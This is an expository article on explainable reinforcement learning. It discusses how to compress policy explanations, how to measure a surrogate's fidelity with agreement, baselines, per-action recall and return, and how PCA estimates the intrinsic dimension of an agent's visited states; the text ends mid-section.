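# Choosing how many dimensions to keep when explaining a reinforcement learning agent

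## Policies, state and action dimensions, and compressed explanations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over a whole run, or episode.

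Most recent agents choose their actions with a neural network, and nobody can work out a rule of behaviour by reading its weights. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to provide readable explanations, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 of its papers. A readable explanation has to be far smaller than the network and usually has to mention far fewer quantities than the agent receives, so its writer must decide what to leave out.

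### The formal model

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, writes as a tuple $(S, A, p, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s, a)$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action.

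A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent turns a state into an action. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, $\pi(s) = a$. A stochastic policy gives a probability for each action, $\pi(a \mid s)$. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with discounting:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

If no single reward exceeds $R_{max}$ and $\gamma$ is below 1, the return cannot exceed $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. For tasks of fixed length, researchers often use the undiscounted sum of rewards instead. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

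A state is usually a list of numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$. Each number is a state feature, and $n$ is the dimensionality of the state. Actions can be continuous or discrete. A robot may set $m$ motors at once, each to any value in a range, so its action is continuous and has $m$ dimensions. A game-playing agent picks one of $K$ options, so its action is discrete and the relevant size is $K$.

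An agent also reaches some of its possible states more often than others. Its visited states are those it reaches while following its own policy, weighted by frequency, and they typically make up a tiny part of $S$.

### How large the spaces get

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play seven video games from the screen image. They converted each 210 by 160 pixel colour frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84, and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. They needed the crop only because their graphics-card code expected square images. Each state stacked the last four processed frames, giving 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. The number of available actions ranged from 4 to 18, depending on the game.

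*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single frame doesn't show velocity, and the policy needs to know which way the ball is moving to play. Although each of the four frames is nearly a copy of the one before, cutting the stack to one would remove this information along with three quarters of the numbers.

The second case is a simulated robot. Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, a standard test environment, has a two-legged figure that earns reward for staying upright and moving forward and loses some for large torques and hard contacts. The action is a list of 17 torques, one per joint axis, each between −0.4 and 0.4. The state has 348 numbers:

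| Kind of reading | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Positions and joint angles | 22 |
| Velocities of the same parts | 23 |
| Mass and inertia of 13 body parts | 130 |
| Velocities of the body parts about the centre of mass | 78 |
| Actuator forces at the joints | 17 |
| External forces on the body parts | 78 |

Much of this list is redundant. The masses never change, so the 130 inertia numbers can be computed from the pose, and the 78 body velocities can be computed from the pose and the joint velocities. Gymnasium listed 376 numbers for an earlier version of the environment, but 28 of them, which belonged to the fixed world body and the root joint, were always 0. Removing these 28 made training slightly faster without taking any information from the agent.

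Both counts therefore depend partly on how someone chose to represent the state. They set an upper limit on how many quantities an explanation might have to mention, but give little indication of how many the behaviour depends on.

### Explaining a policy, or training a simpler one

A compressed explanation describes a policy using fewer features, codes, groups or actions than the policy itself uses. One common form is the surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the policy by ordinary supervised learning. Researchers run the agent, record each state with the action it chose, and fit a small model that predicts the action from the state. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) state the general aim as finding, for a given policy $\pi$, a small $\hat{\pi}$ whose actions stay close to those of $\pi$. They separately evaluate its closeness to the policy (its fidelity), the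 return it earns when it controls the agent, and its size.

A surrogate of this sort is a global explanation, because it describes the policy as a whole. A local explanation covers a single decision, for example why the agent braked here or what would have had to differ for it to drive on. The scope affects how much an explanation can leave out. Each decision may depend on only two or three features, but different decisions may depend on different ones, so the local explanation can be short in every state even when the global one is long. Local methods can also be exact where global ones approximate. *STACHE* (2025) searches the discrete states around a given decision and describes the policy itself, without training a surrogate to imitate it, but the result doesn't cover what the agent does elsewhere.

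Surrogates are easy to confuse with policies that are simple from the start. In the second approach, the researcher trains a decision tree, a short program or an equation to do the task and reads the result, so there is no opaque network to explain afterwards. *TREX* (2026) uses the usual terms, post-hoc for explanations made after training and intrinsic for agents that are readable by design. Among the works that build readable policies, Saulières counts 34 that fit surrogates and 54 that learn an understandable policy directly.

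*Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) argues for training the simple policy directly, because a policy with a fixed limit on its complexity might need a vastly different strategy from a complex one. It argues that reinforcement learning within that limit can find such a strategy where imitation cannot. This is a sound reason to replace a network, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain the network already in use, because the new policy is a different agent with its own behaviour.

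People also make the opposite mistake of taking a surrogate's success at the task as proof that it explains the policy. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted several surrogates to an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. One, a logistic regression, earned 198.4% of the original agent's return. It was a better controller, but it must describe the agent's policy wrongly somewhere, because an exact copy would have earned the same return as the original. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the reader gets the approximated model, "not the original policy", and that a surrogate is trained only on the states in its examples and may fail in unfamiliar ones.

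That caution no longer applies if the surrogate replaces the network in controlling the agent, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest their rule models could be used this way. But their tests only went up to 17 state features and 6 action dimensions, whereas the humanoid has 348 and 17, and they expect that larger tasks may need their dimensions reduced first.

### Four operations under one name

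"Reducing dimensionality" can mean any of four things, and they fail in different ways.

**Dropping features** keeps some of the original numbers and discards the rest. The remaining features keep their meaning, so a reader who understood "torso height" before still understands it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues remove a feature from a linear formula in their surrogate when its coefficient is tiny or when removing it barely raises the error. However, information is often spread over many features, and then none of them can be dropped without losing some of it.

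**Combining features** means computing new features from the original ones. The simplest version takes weighted sums, $z = Wx$, where $x$ is the original list of $n$ numbers and $z$ is a shorter list of $k$. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the weights that let $x$ be rebuilt from $z$ with the least squared error, and these weights can be calculated directly. An autoencoder instead uses one neural network to compress the input and another to rebuild it; MIT's *Representation Learning (Autoencoders)* presents it as a generalisation of PCA. Neither method takes the policy into account, so $z$ can lose a feature that varies little but determines when the agent brakes, with almost no increase in the error.

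**Grouping states** leaves the features unchanged and sorts whole states into classes. The explanation treats each class, called an abstract state, as a single situation. Methods differ in how they test whether states belong together. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) lists several tests, including whether the states have the same optimal action and, more strictly, whether each action has the same optimal value in both states. Bisimulation is stricter still. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it as requiring every action to give the same immediate reward in both states and lead to the same classes with the same probabilities. Stricter tests preserve more detail but merge fewer states. Many clustering methods apply no such test, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) objects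 that they often rely on a limited set of recorded runs, with no formal check of how well the groups reflect the agent's decisions.

**Merging or combining actions** reduces the number of outputs a policy has. If the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, some of them can be merged. The full Atari joystick has 18 settings because each of nine directions (counting "centre") can be used with or without the fire button. In a game where the button does nothing, these can be merged into nine without loss. If the controls are continuous, one looks for controls that vary together. *SAR* (2023) records the muscle commands of a simulated body, extracts a few patterns of muscles activating together, called synergies, and maps any setting of those patterns back to a full set of commands. *Lambda-Hold Control* (2026) notes that with a fixed set of synergies, the mapping cannot adapt while the body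 moves, whereas human synergies change with the task.

An explanation can use several of these at once, so saying only that it "has five dimensions" is ambiguous. The five could be original readings, mixtures of all the readings, or patterns of motor command.

### The number kept and the map that produces it

Even when the operation is named, the number of dimensions doesn't fully measure how complex an explanation is, because the map from the original state to the compressed one can also be complex.

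For two Atari games, Qian and colleagues pass the stacked frames through a convolutional neural network that reduces 28,224 input values to 16 features, a factor of 1,764. They then fit small surrogate models to these features. One rule in their decision tree for *Ms. Pac-Man* chooses action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. These comparisons are easy to check, but it is hard to tell what on the screen feature 13 responds to, because a neural network computes it. Shapley values, which divide credit among inputs, can rank the features but don't identify what they represent. In the spacecraft task, the inputs are velocity, angle and leg contact, so the surrogate's formulas can be interpreted directly. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this contrast and leave naming the Atari features to future work.

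Taken to the limit, the count becomes meaningless. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows that a single number $\alpha$ can reproduce any dataset to any chosen accuracy through the formula

$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\left(2^{x\tau} \arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right)$$

where $x$ is the position of a value in the dataset and $\tau$ sets the accuracy. A simpler version of the trick shows why it works. Write every value in binary with $\tau$ digits, string the digits together, and read the result as one long binary fraction; shifting the fraction by $\tau$ places brings up the next value. A thousand values at 8 bits each need about 2,400 decimal digits. By the count this is a one-dimensional description, yet it has compressed nothing. A dimension count is informative only alongside the precision of each number and some limit on the machinery that encodes and decodes it.

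Researchers have therefore tried to measure the whole explanation. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count the non-zero coefficients in a surrogate's conditions and formulas, then add the number of conditions needed to define its regions. In a task with two state features, where a car must rock its way out of a valley, their two-rule surrogate has a size of 16 and performs as well as the original policy. Their conditions test weighted sums of features, which shortens the tree but makes each condition harder to read than "speed above 3". *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) measures a policy's size and the time it takes to compute one action on a fixed processor. On the spacecraft task, the researchers could simplify policies up to a point without losing reward. The type of policy that best balanced simplicity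 and reward depended on the problem. Such measures reveal a large network hidden in front of a small tree, provided that whoever reports the size counts the network too.

### A small example: the cart

A policy small enough to work out by hand makes these choices easier to compare. A cart observes three yes-or-no features at each step:

- an obstacle is near, with probability 0.1;
- the cart is moving fast, with probability 0.5;
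- the battery is low, with probability 0.04.

The three are independent. The cart brakes if it is moving fast and an obstacle is near. If it doesn't brake, it charges when the battery is low and drives when it isn't. It therefore brakes in 5% of steps, charges in 3.8% and drives in 91.2%.

All four operations apply to it:

| Operation | One way to apply it to the cart |
|---|---|
| Dropping features | Leave out the battery reading |
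| Combining features | Replace "near" and "fast" with one feature, "near and fast" |
| Grouping states | Sort the eight possible states into three groups, one per action |
| Merging actions | Treat charging and driving as one action, "does not brake" |

If an explanation leaves out the battery, a reader cannot tell when the cart charges. Replacing "near" and "fast" with their combination loses nothing the policy uses, although a reader can no longer tell a slow cart beside an obstacle from a fast one on an open road. "Near" and "fast" are enough to explain why the cart braked at a particular moment, since the battery could not have changed the outcome, but an explanation of the whole policy has to include all three readings in some form.

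## Deciding what the explanation must be faithful to

How small an explanation can be depends on what one measures, so the measure has to be chosen before the size. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains agents that tilt the antennas of seven simulated mobile-phone base stations. The method divides each state feature into levels such as "low" and "high", lists the conditions under which the agent takes each action, and turns the list into rules that can control the antennas. A version with two levels per feature matched the agent's action in 70.4% of recorded states and earned 98% of the agent's reward. A version with six levels matched the action in 80.2% of states but earned only 91% of the reward. The versions also used different thresholds, so the number of levels may not account for the whole difference.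 Terra and colleagues recommend six levels for representing the agent and two for replacing it.

The features needed to explain the cart described earlier also depend on what the explanation is for. An explanation needs no features to agree with the cart's policy 90% of the time, two to agree 96% of the time, and the battery reading to show when the cart charges.

### Action agreement and the majority-action baseline

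Action agreement is the simplest measure of fidelity. For a policy $\pi$, a surrogate $\hat\pi$ and a set $D$ of test states, it is

$$F = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. Qian and colleagues use this formula. It requires only recorded states and actions, and it suits a reader who wants to predict what the agent will do next. Its weakness is that every state counts equally, so the score depends mostly on common actions.

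The cart drives in 91.2% of steps, so a surrogate that ignores all three readings and always drives agrees with the policy in 91.2% of visited states. A better surrogate uses the obstacle and speed readings. It brakes when an obstacle is near and the cart is fast, and drives otherwise. It agrees with the policy whenever the policy brakes (5% of steps) or drives (91.2%), which is 96.2% of steps. The remaining 3.8% is every step in which the cart should charge. If this surrogate controlled the cart, the cart would never charge and would run flat.

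Any agreement score should therefore stand beside the score of a surrogate that uses no information about the state. Let $p(a)$ be the share of tested states in which the policy takes action $a$. Without state information, a surrogate can only choose each action with some fixed probability $q(a)$, and its expected agreement is $\sum_a q(a)\,p(a)$. This is a weighted average of the shares, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and always choosing the commonest action reaches that limit. The majority-action baseline is

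$$b = \max_a p(a)$$

and $(F - b)/(1 - b)$ gives the share of the remaining gap that a surrogate closes. For the obstacle-and-speed surrogate this is $(0.962 - 0.912)/(1 - 0.912) = 0.57$, which is much less impressive than 96.2%.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit for any compressed state $z$. A surrogate does best by picking the most common action for each value of $z$, so its agreement cannot exceed $\sum_z P(z)\max_a P(a \mid z)$. For obstacle and speed, this limit is $0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.96 = 0.962$. Even a complicated rule cannot exceed it using only those two readings, so a higher score requires another feature.

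Qian and colleagues found an extreme case in two Atari games, where agents trained with the A2C algorithm took a single action throughout. The baseline was therefore 100%, and every surrogate matched the agents trivially. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a milder case, an agent that reconfigures an electricity grid and has 219 possible actions. It used 149 of them in the recorded critical states, but chose one about 2,700 times and another about 1,540 times. The paper gives this concentration as a reason a compact surrogate can succeed. It is also a reason to check the baseline before taking a high agreement score as evidence that the surrogate describes the other 147 actions.

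### Agreement for each action

Calculating agreement separately for each action exposes the missing charges. Recall is the share of the policy's uses of an action that the surrogate reproduces, and precision is the share of the surrogate's uses that are correct:

$$\text{recall}_a = P(\hat\pi(s) = a \mid \pi(s) = a), \qquad \text{precision}_a = P(\pi(s) = a \mid \hat\pi(s) = a)$$

A surrogate that always charges gets perfect recall for charging, so researchers often combine recall with precision in the F1 score, $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$.

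A third surrogate for the cart uses only the battery reading. It charges the cart when the battery is low and drives it otherwise.

| Surrogate | Agreement | Recall, braking | Recall, charging | Recall, driving | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive | 91.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.32 |
| Obstacle and speed | 96.2% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.66 |
| Battery only | 95.0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.65 |

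The last two differ by 1.2 points in agreement and hardly at all in mean F1, yet one runs out of battery and the other drives into obstacles. Reporting only the average over actions would also miss this difference, so the report should include the recall of each action.

Terra and colleagues found a similar gap in the task where a car must rock its way out of a valley. With two levels per feature, their rules had 87.9% agreement but an average recall of only 62.7%, while with five levels both were 91.6%. The reward hardly changed, rising from −69.7 to −68.8 on a scale where −100 means failure, so someone choosing the number of levels by reward, or even by agreement, might well have stopped at two.

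*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* uses another measure for individual actions, the activation rate, which is how often each extracted rule contributes to a decision. The rate was high for "slower" and "faster" and lower for "idle", a difference that one could not see from the agent's total return.

The main difficulty with these measures is that there are few examples of rare actions. In 1,000 recorded steps the cart charges about 38 times, so an estimated recall of 80% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Recall also counts every miss of an action equally, whether or not the miss matters.

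### Distance between actions

Action agreement works badly for stochastic policies. Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.51 and drives with probability 0.49, and a surrogate has these the other way round. Their most likely actions differ, although their behaviour is almost the same. A surrogate that brakes with probability 0.99 has the right most likely action but behaves quite differently. The total variation distance compares the probabilities themselves:

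$$d(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s)\right|$$

It is 0.02 for the first surrogate and 0.48 for the second. A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log[\pi(a \mid s)/\hat\pi(a \mid s)]$. It heavily penalises a surrogate for giving a very low probability to an action the agent takes, and becomes infinite if that probability is zero. This is a problem for a decision tree that has one action per leaf.

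The power-grid study shows another reason to compare probabilities. For each state, it recorded three actions sampled from the agent's distribution, so the same state could appear with different actions. If an agent takes its most probable action 60% of the time in some state, the best expected agreement between any surrogate and the sampled actions there is 60%. Distances between probability distributions avoid this problem, but they require access to the agent's probabilities, and they treat two actions as different even if both have the same effect.

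Continuous actions almost never match exactly, so researchers measure the size of the error. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the mean squared error, the average of $\lVert \pi(s) - \hat\pi(s) \rVert^2$ over test states. The equivalent of the majority-action baseline is a surrogate that always outputs the agent's average action. Its mean squared error equals the variance of the agent's actions. When there are many controls, a single total doesn't show how the error is distributed among them. For the humanoid, an error of 0.1 in each of the 17 torques gives the same squared error as an error of 0.41 in one torque and none in the others, but the second seems much more likely to make it fall. Reporting the error for each control distinguishes these cases.

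### Value error and return

None of these measures shows what a mistake costs. Value error does, by comparing the policy's expected return with the expected return if the surrogate chooses one action and the policy then takes over again:

$$\ell(s) = V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s, \hat\pi(s))$$

The value error is zero when the actions agree, and also when they differ but are equally good. An explanation could therefore have no value error and still describe the agent as going left around obstacles when it always goes right. Calculating the error also usually relies on the agent's own value estimates, which may be wrong in the states where the agent makes mistakes.

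Value error can also be misleadingly small because it considers one action at a time. If the cart skips one charge and then returns to its normal policy, it charges at the next opportunity and loses almost nothing. But a surrogate that never charges loses everything once the battery is empty.

The return of the surrogate includes such lasting effects. Qian and colleagues and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues both run the surrogate in the task and report $J(\hat\pi)/J(\pi)$, where $J$ is average return. This is the right measure for someone who wants to replace the network, but very different policies can earn the same return. The ratio also becomes awkward when returns can be negative. One of Qian and colleagues' linear surrogates scored −1471.0% of the agent's return on the spacecraft task, and if both returns were negative, a ratio above 100% would mean the surrogate had done worse. A safer scale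 puts a random policy at 0 and the agent at 1:

$$\frac{J(\hat\pi) - J_{\text{random}}}{J(\pi) - J_{\text{random}}}$$

Value error and return are closely related. In a task of fixed length $T$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \hat\pi}\left[V_t^\pi(s_t) - Q_t^\pi(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t))\right]$$

so the one-step errors add up exactly to the lost return, provided one measures them in the states that the surrogate reaches. For the cart, these include long stretches with a nearly empty battery, where another missed charge is expensive. In the states that the original policy reaches, the same surrogate can have a very small value error.

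### The states in the test

Every measure above is an average over some set of states, and changing the set can change the result more than changing the surrogate does. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, separates fidelity on the states the agent visits, on the states the surrogate visits, and on states chosen for their interest, such as those with a critical effect on return. The cart's agreement scores differ widely between such sets:

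| Surrogate | Policy's visited states | All eight possible states, counted equally | Visited states with a low battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive | 91.2% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Obstacle and speed | 96.2% | 62.5% | 5% |
| Battery only | 95.0% | 75.0% | 95% |

The baseline also changes. Always charging would match the agent's action in 95% of the visited states with a low battery, so the battery-only surrogate gains nothing over that baseline there.

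If the obstacle-and-speed surrogate controls the cart, the battery eventually becomes low and stays low. Agreement on the states the surrogate visits then falls from 96.2% towards 5%, although neither policy has changed. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), which fits surrogates to language-model agents, explains that accurate predictions on a test set don't show that a surrogate can replace an agent, because the surrogate's own actions change the inputs it will receive. The study therefore checks separately whether those inputs fall within the range of the training data. Even before considering how errors accumulate over an episode, an agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing which states it was measured on.

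Bewley also warns against running the agent and surrogate separately and comparing their actions at each time step. After their first disagreement they may be in different states, where even identical policies could choose different actions. One can instead compare how often each state-action pair occurs under the two policies. A perfect match would mean that the policies are identical in every state they visit, but Bewley notes that a small surrogate cannot match perfectly, and a closer match need not improve either its agreement with the agent or its return.

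### Fidelity to the agent or performance on the task

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that one should pursue either fidelity or accuracy and leave the other out of the evaluation. He was writing about readable rules extracted from neural networks that classify examples. Let $h(x)$ be the correct answer, $f_N(x)$ the network's answer and $f_R(x)$ the answer given by the rules. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - P(f_R \neq f_N), \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - P(f_R \neq h)$$

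When the network gets an example wrong, the rules cannot match both its answer and the correct one, so their fidelity to the network and their accuracy cannot both be 100%. If the network is right 90% of the time, rules that score 100% on either measure score 90% on the other.

Zhou proposes deciding what the rules are for. Rule extraction "using" neural networks uses the network to obtain an accurate, readable system, and the rules' fidelity to the network is irrelevant. When the aim is to understand the network itself, which Zhou calls rule extraction "for" neural networks, accuracy is irrelevant. He considers it undesirable for these rules to be more accurate than the network, because they then cannot show how it works.

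Bewley applies this to reinforcement learning, where there is no list of correct actions and return takes the place of accuracy. The conflict is worse there because an agent can achieve the same return in many ways and each disagreement can lead to new states. He would judge an explanation by some form of fidelity and would not run it as a controller. His examples suggest how far the measures can diverge. In one, with simulated cars, medium-sized decision trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest trees, even though the largest had at least 99.9% agreement on unseen test data. In another, Coppens and colleagues trained trees to imitate an agent in a Mario game. The trees' reward levelled off about 30% below the agent's, and going from depth 6 to depth 7 doubled the tree's size without improving it.

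Bewley's rule about what to report seems too strict. If a surrogate's return is higher or lower than its agent's, the surrogate must misdescribe the agent somewhere. The spacecraft surrogate, for example, earned 198.4% of its agent's return. A difference in return can also reveal an omission that agreement on visited states hides, such as the cart's missing charges. Equal returns don't prove that the surrogate is faithful. Someone who only wants to understand the agent can still learn from a poor return, as long as they don't treat a good one as a sign of fidelity.

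The two goals also conflict less than Zhou's example might suggest. His dilemma arises when the original policy is wrong, but a small surrogate also makes its own mistakes, and correcting those can improve both scores. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) trained trees to maximise reward instead of classification accuracy and reported that both performance and consistency with the original policy improved.

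Papers commonly report both return and agreement. Terra and colleagues and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do so, and Qian and colleagues treat return as primary and agreement as a secondary diagnostic. Zhou's argument still applies to the choice of size. The antenna rules would need six levels on one criterion and two on the other, and averaging the two scores would only hide the decision about which criterion to use.

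### Adding fidelity to the training signal

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make surrogates agree more closely with the agent during training. They were responding to methods such as VIPER, a 2018 technique that trains decision trees mainly on states where a wrong action could be costly. VIPER's loss for a state is

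$$\left[V^\pi(s) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)\right]\mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(s) \neq \pi(s)]$$

so a disagreement matters only in proportion to the return it could lose. Liu and colleagues objected that this favours reward over faithful explanation. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for differing from the agent:

$$R_t = U_t - \eta\left(\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s)\right)^2$$

$U_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onward, and a larger $\eta$ gives more weight to fidelity. Optimising this objective directly was too complex, so the method uses an approximation. The agent and surrogate share control while the method collects data and fits a new surrogate. The new surrogate replaces the old one if it has a higher penalised return over a fixed number of steps. The method then ranks the surrogates using short tests and keeps at most ten.

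They tested FIPE on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, averaging over ten training runs with 20 test episodes each. They compared it with VIPER and with DAgger, an older imitation method in which the surrogate sometimes takes control and learns what the agent would have done. The table gives the results for battles with three and eight units a side.

| Surrogate | Wins, 3 a side | Agreement, 3 a side | Wins, 8 a side | Agreement, 8 a side |
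|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, decision tree | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| VIPER, decision tree | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| FIPE, decision tree | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 94.4% | 92.3% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

FIPE clearly helped in the smaller battle, where its tree had 17.6 points higher agreement than DAgger's and won more often. In the larger battle, its agreement was only 2.4 points higher. The larger battle also shows that agreement can be a poor guide to performance. The DAgger and VIPER trees had almost equal agreement, but one won 22.8% of its battles and the other 0.7%. The support vector machine had slightly lower agreement than FIPE's tree but won more than three times as often. Liu and colleagues don't give the majority-action baseline, so it is unclear how much of the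 roughly 77% agreement comes from a few common actions.

They also rank the methods by the average of normalised reward and agreement. Zhou advised against this mixture, since a faithful copy of a weak agent can receive the same score as a strong controller that behaves differently.

### Fidelity of a set of demonstrations

Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, use "fidelity" to judge a set of recordings of a policy at work. An evolutionary search varies the starting states to find informative recordings, guided by a score that combines the diversity of behaviour, the certainty of the agent's choices and the diversity of the whole set. This score is the "surrogate" in their title, and no second policy imitates the agent. Measuring action agreement would be pointless, because the agent itself produces every action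 in the recordings. Altmann and colleagues instead assess the quality of the selection with several measures, including plots of the agent's paths, a measure based on reward, and interquartile means of fidelity, which average the middle half of the scores.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) cites Altmann and colleagues when introducing fidelity, but defines its own score as the percentage of states in which the surrogate's action matches the agent's. That score is not comparable to one for a set of recordings, so readers have to check the formula behind any reported "fidelity".

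### Matching the measure to the purpose

If the explanation is meant to predict the agent's next action, agreement on visited states is the natural measure, provided the report includes the baseline and the recall of each action. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that generates an explanation only if its surrogate, a decision tree, chooses the same action as the agent. This avoids explaining an action the agent didn't take, but with the cart's obstacle-and-speed surrogate it would leave every charging decision unexplained. Such a system should report how many decisions it skips for each action.

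Someone looking for failures needs the explanation to reproduce the agent's mistakes, so a surrogate that performs better than the agent is a warning sign. The test should concentrate on states shortly before the agent fails and on states where a wrong action could greatly reduce the expected return, which are those with a large $V^\pi(s) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$.

Agreement between an agent and its surrogate in visited states cannot show which inputs the agent uses. The humanoid's inertia readings, for example, follow from its pose, so a surrogate could use them instead of the joint angles and match the agent equally well. To detect this, an auditor has to change one input while holding the others fixed, then check whether the agent and surrogate respond alike. Interventional consistency applies a similar test to causal summaries. However, the altered states may be physically impossible, and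 the agent's response to them may have little to do with its normal behaviour.

| Purpose | Main measure | States to test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Action agreement against the majority-action baseline, plus recall and F1 for each action | The agent's visited states |
| Find failures | Agreement with the agent's actions, including its mistakes, weighted by what a wrong action could cost | States before failures and states where much is at stake |
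| Audit which inputs the agent uses | Share of input changes to which agent and surrogate respond alike | Visited states with one input altered |

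## Estimating how many dimensions the agent's behaviour occupies

The humanoid's state has 348 numbers, but they don't vary independently while it walks. Statisticians call the number of independent directions in which its visited states vary the intrinsic dimension of the data. One can estimate it from a recording alone, before building any explanation. *Lizard Brain* describes it as the smallest number of variables that represent the data with little loss, and notes that it has no agreed mathematical definition. Different methods can therefore give different answers for the same recording.

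The estimate matters because a deterministic policy computes its action from the state. If five numbers are enough to recover the state exactly, they are also enough to recover the action. An explanation may need fewer, since the policy may ignore some of the variation in the state.

### Principal component analysis

The simplest estimate comes from PCA. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe its components as weighted sums of the original variables. The first component has the largest variance possible for weights of a fixed overall size, and each later one has the largest variance possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

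To find the components, one computes the covariance matrix $C$ of the recorded features and solves $Cw_i = \lambda_i w_i$. The eigenvector $w_i$ holds the weights of component $i$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is its variance. The first $k$ of $n$ components explain this share of the total:

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n}$$

An explained-variance cut-off keeps the smallest $k$ that brings the share up to a chosen level, often 90% or 95%.

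Suppose a hopping robot has three readings: the angles of its left and right knees and its forward speed. After rescaling, each has a variance of 1. The knees usually bend together, with a correlation of 0.8, and speed is uncorrelated with both:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Component | Variance | Share | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the knee angles | 1.8 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
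| Forward speed | 1.0 | 33.3% | 93.3% |
| Difference between the knee angles | 0.2 | 6.7% | 100% |

A 90% cut-off gives two dimensions and a 95% cut-off gives three. The third dimension is the difference between the knees, which may well be how the policy detects that the robot is tipping sideways.

Without the rescaling, the estimated number of dimensions would depend on the units. If someone recorded speed in centimetres per second, with a variance of 10,000, and left the angles unchanged, speed would explain 99.98% of the variance and the robot's behaviour would appear one-dimensional. But rescaling also gives a sensor that picks up only faint noise as much weight as any other. Features that never change, such as the humanoid's masses, have to be removed before rescaling because their variance is zero.

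According to *Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry*, there is no straightforward rule for the cut-off. One common method is to plot the eigenvalues in descending order and stop where they level off. Another is to rescale the data and keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component varies more than a single rescaled feature does. *Wearable sensor–derived gait signatures for Parkinson's disease* applied the second method to 22 measurements of how people walk and kept six components, which explained 63.0% of the variance. Each remaining component explained less than 4.6%, so keeping 95% of the variance would have required at least 14 components.

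The eigenvalue rule can also keep components when the data have no structure. *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data* gives the eigenvalues for 300 rows of nine random numbers. Four of them exceeded 1, and all nine exceeded 0.7, a looser threshold that some statisticians prefer. It is safer to also run PCA on random data of the same size and keep only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the random data.

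### Counting dimensions from nearest neighbours

PCA counts straight directions, so it overcounts dimensions when the data are curved. If a robot arm swings its hand around a circle, a single angle gives the hand's position, but PCA counts two dimensions because the horizontal and vertical coordinates each account for half the variance.

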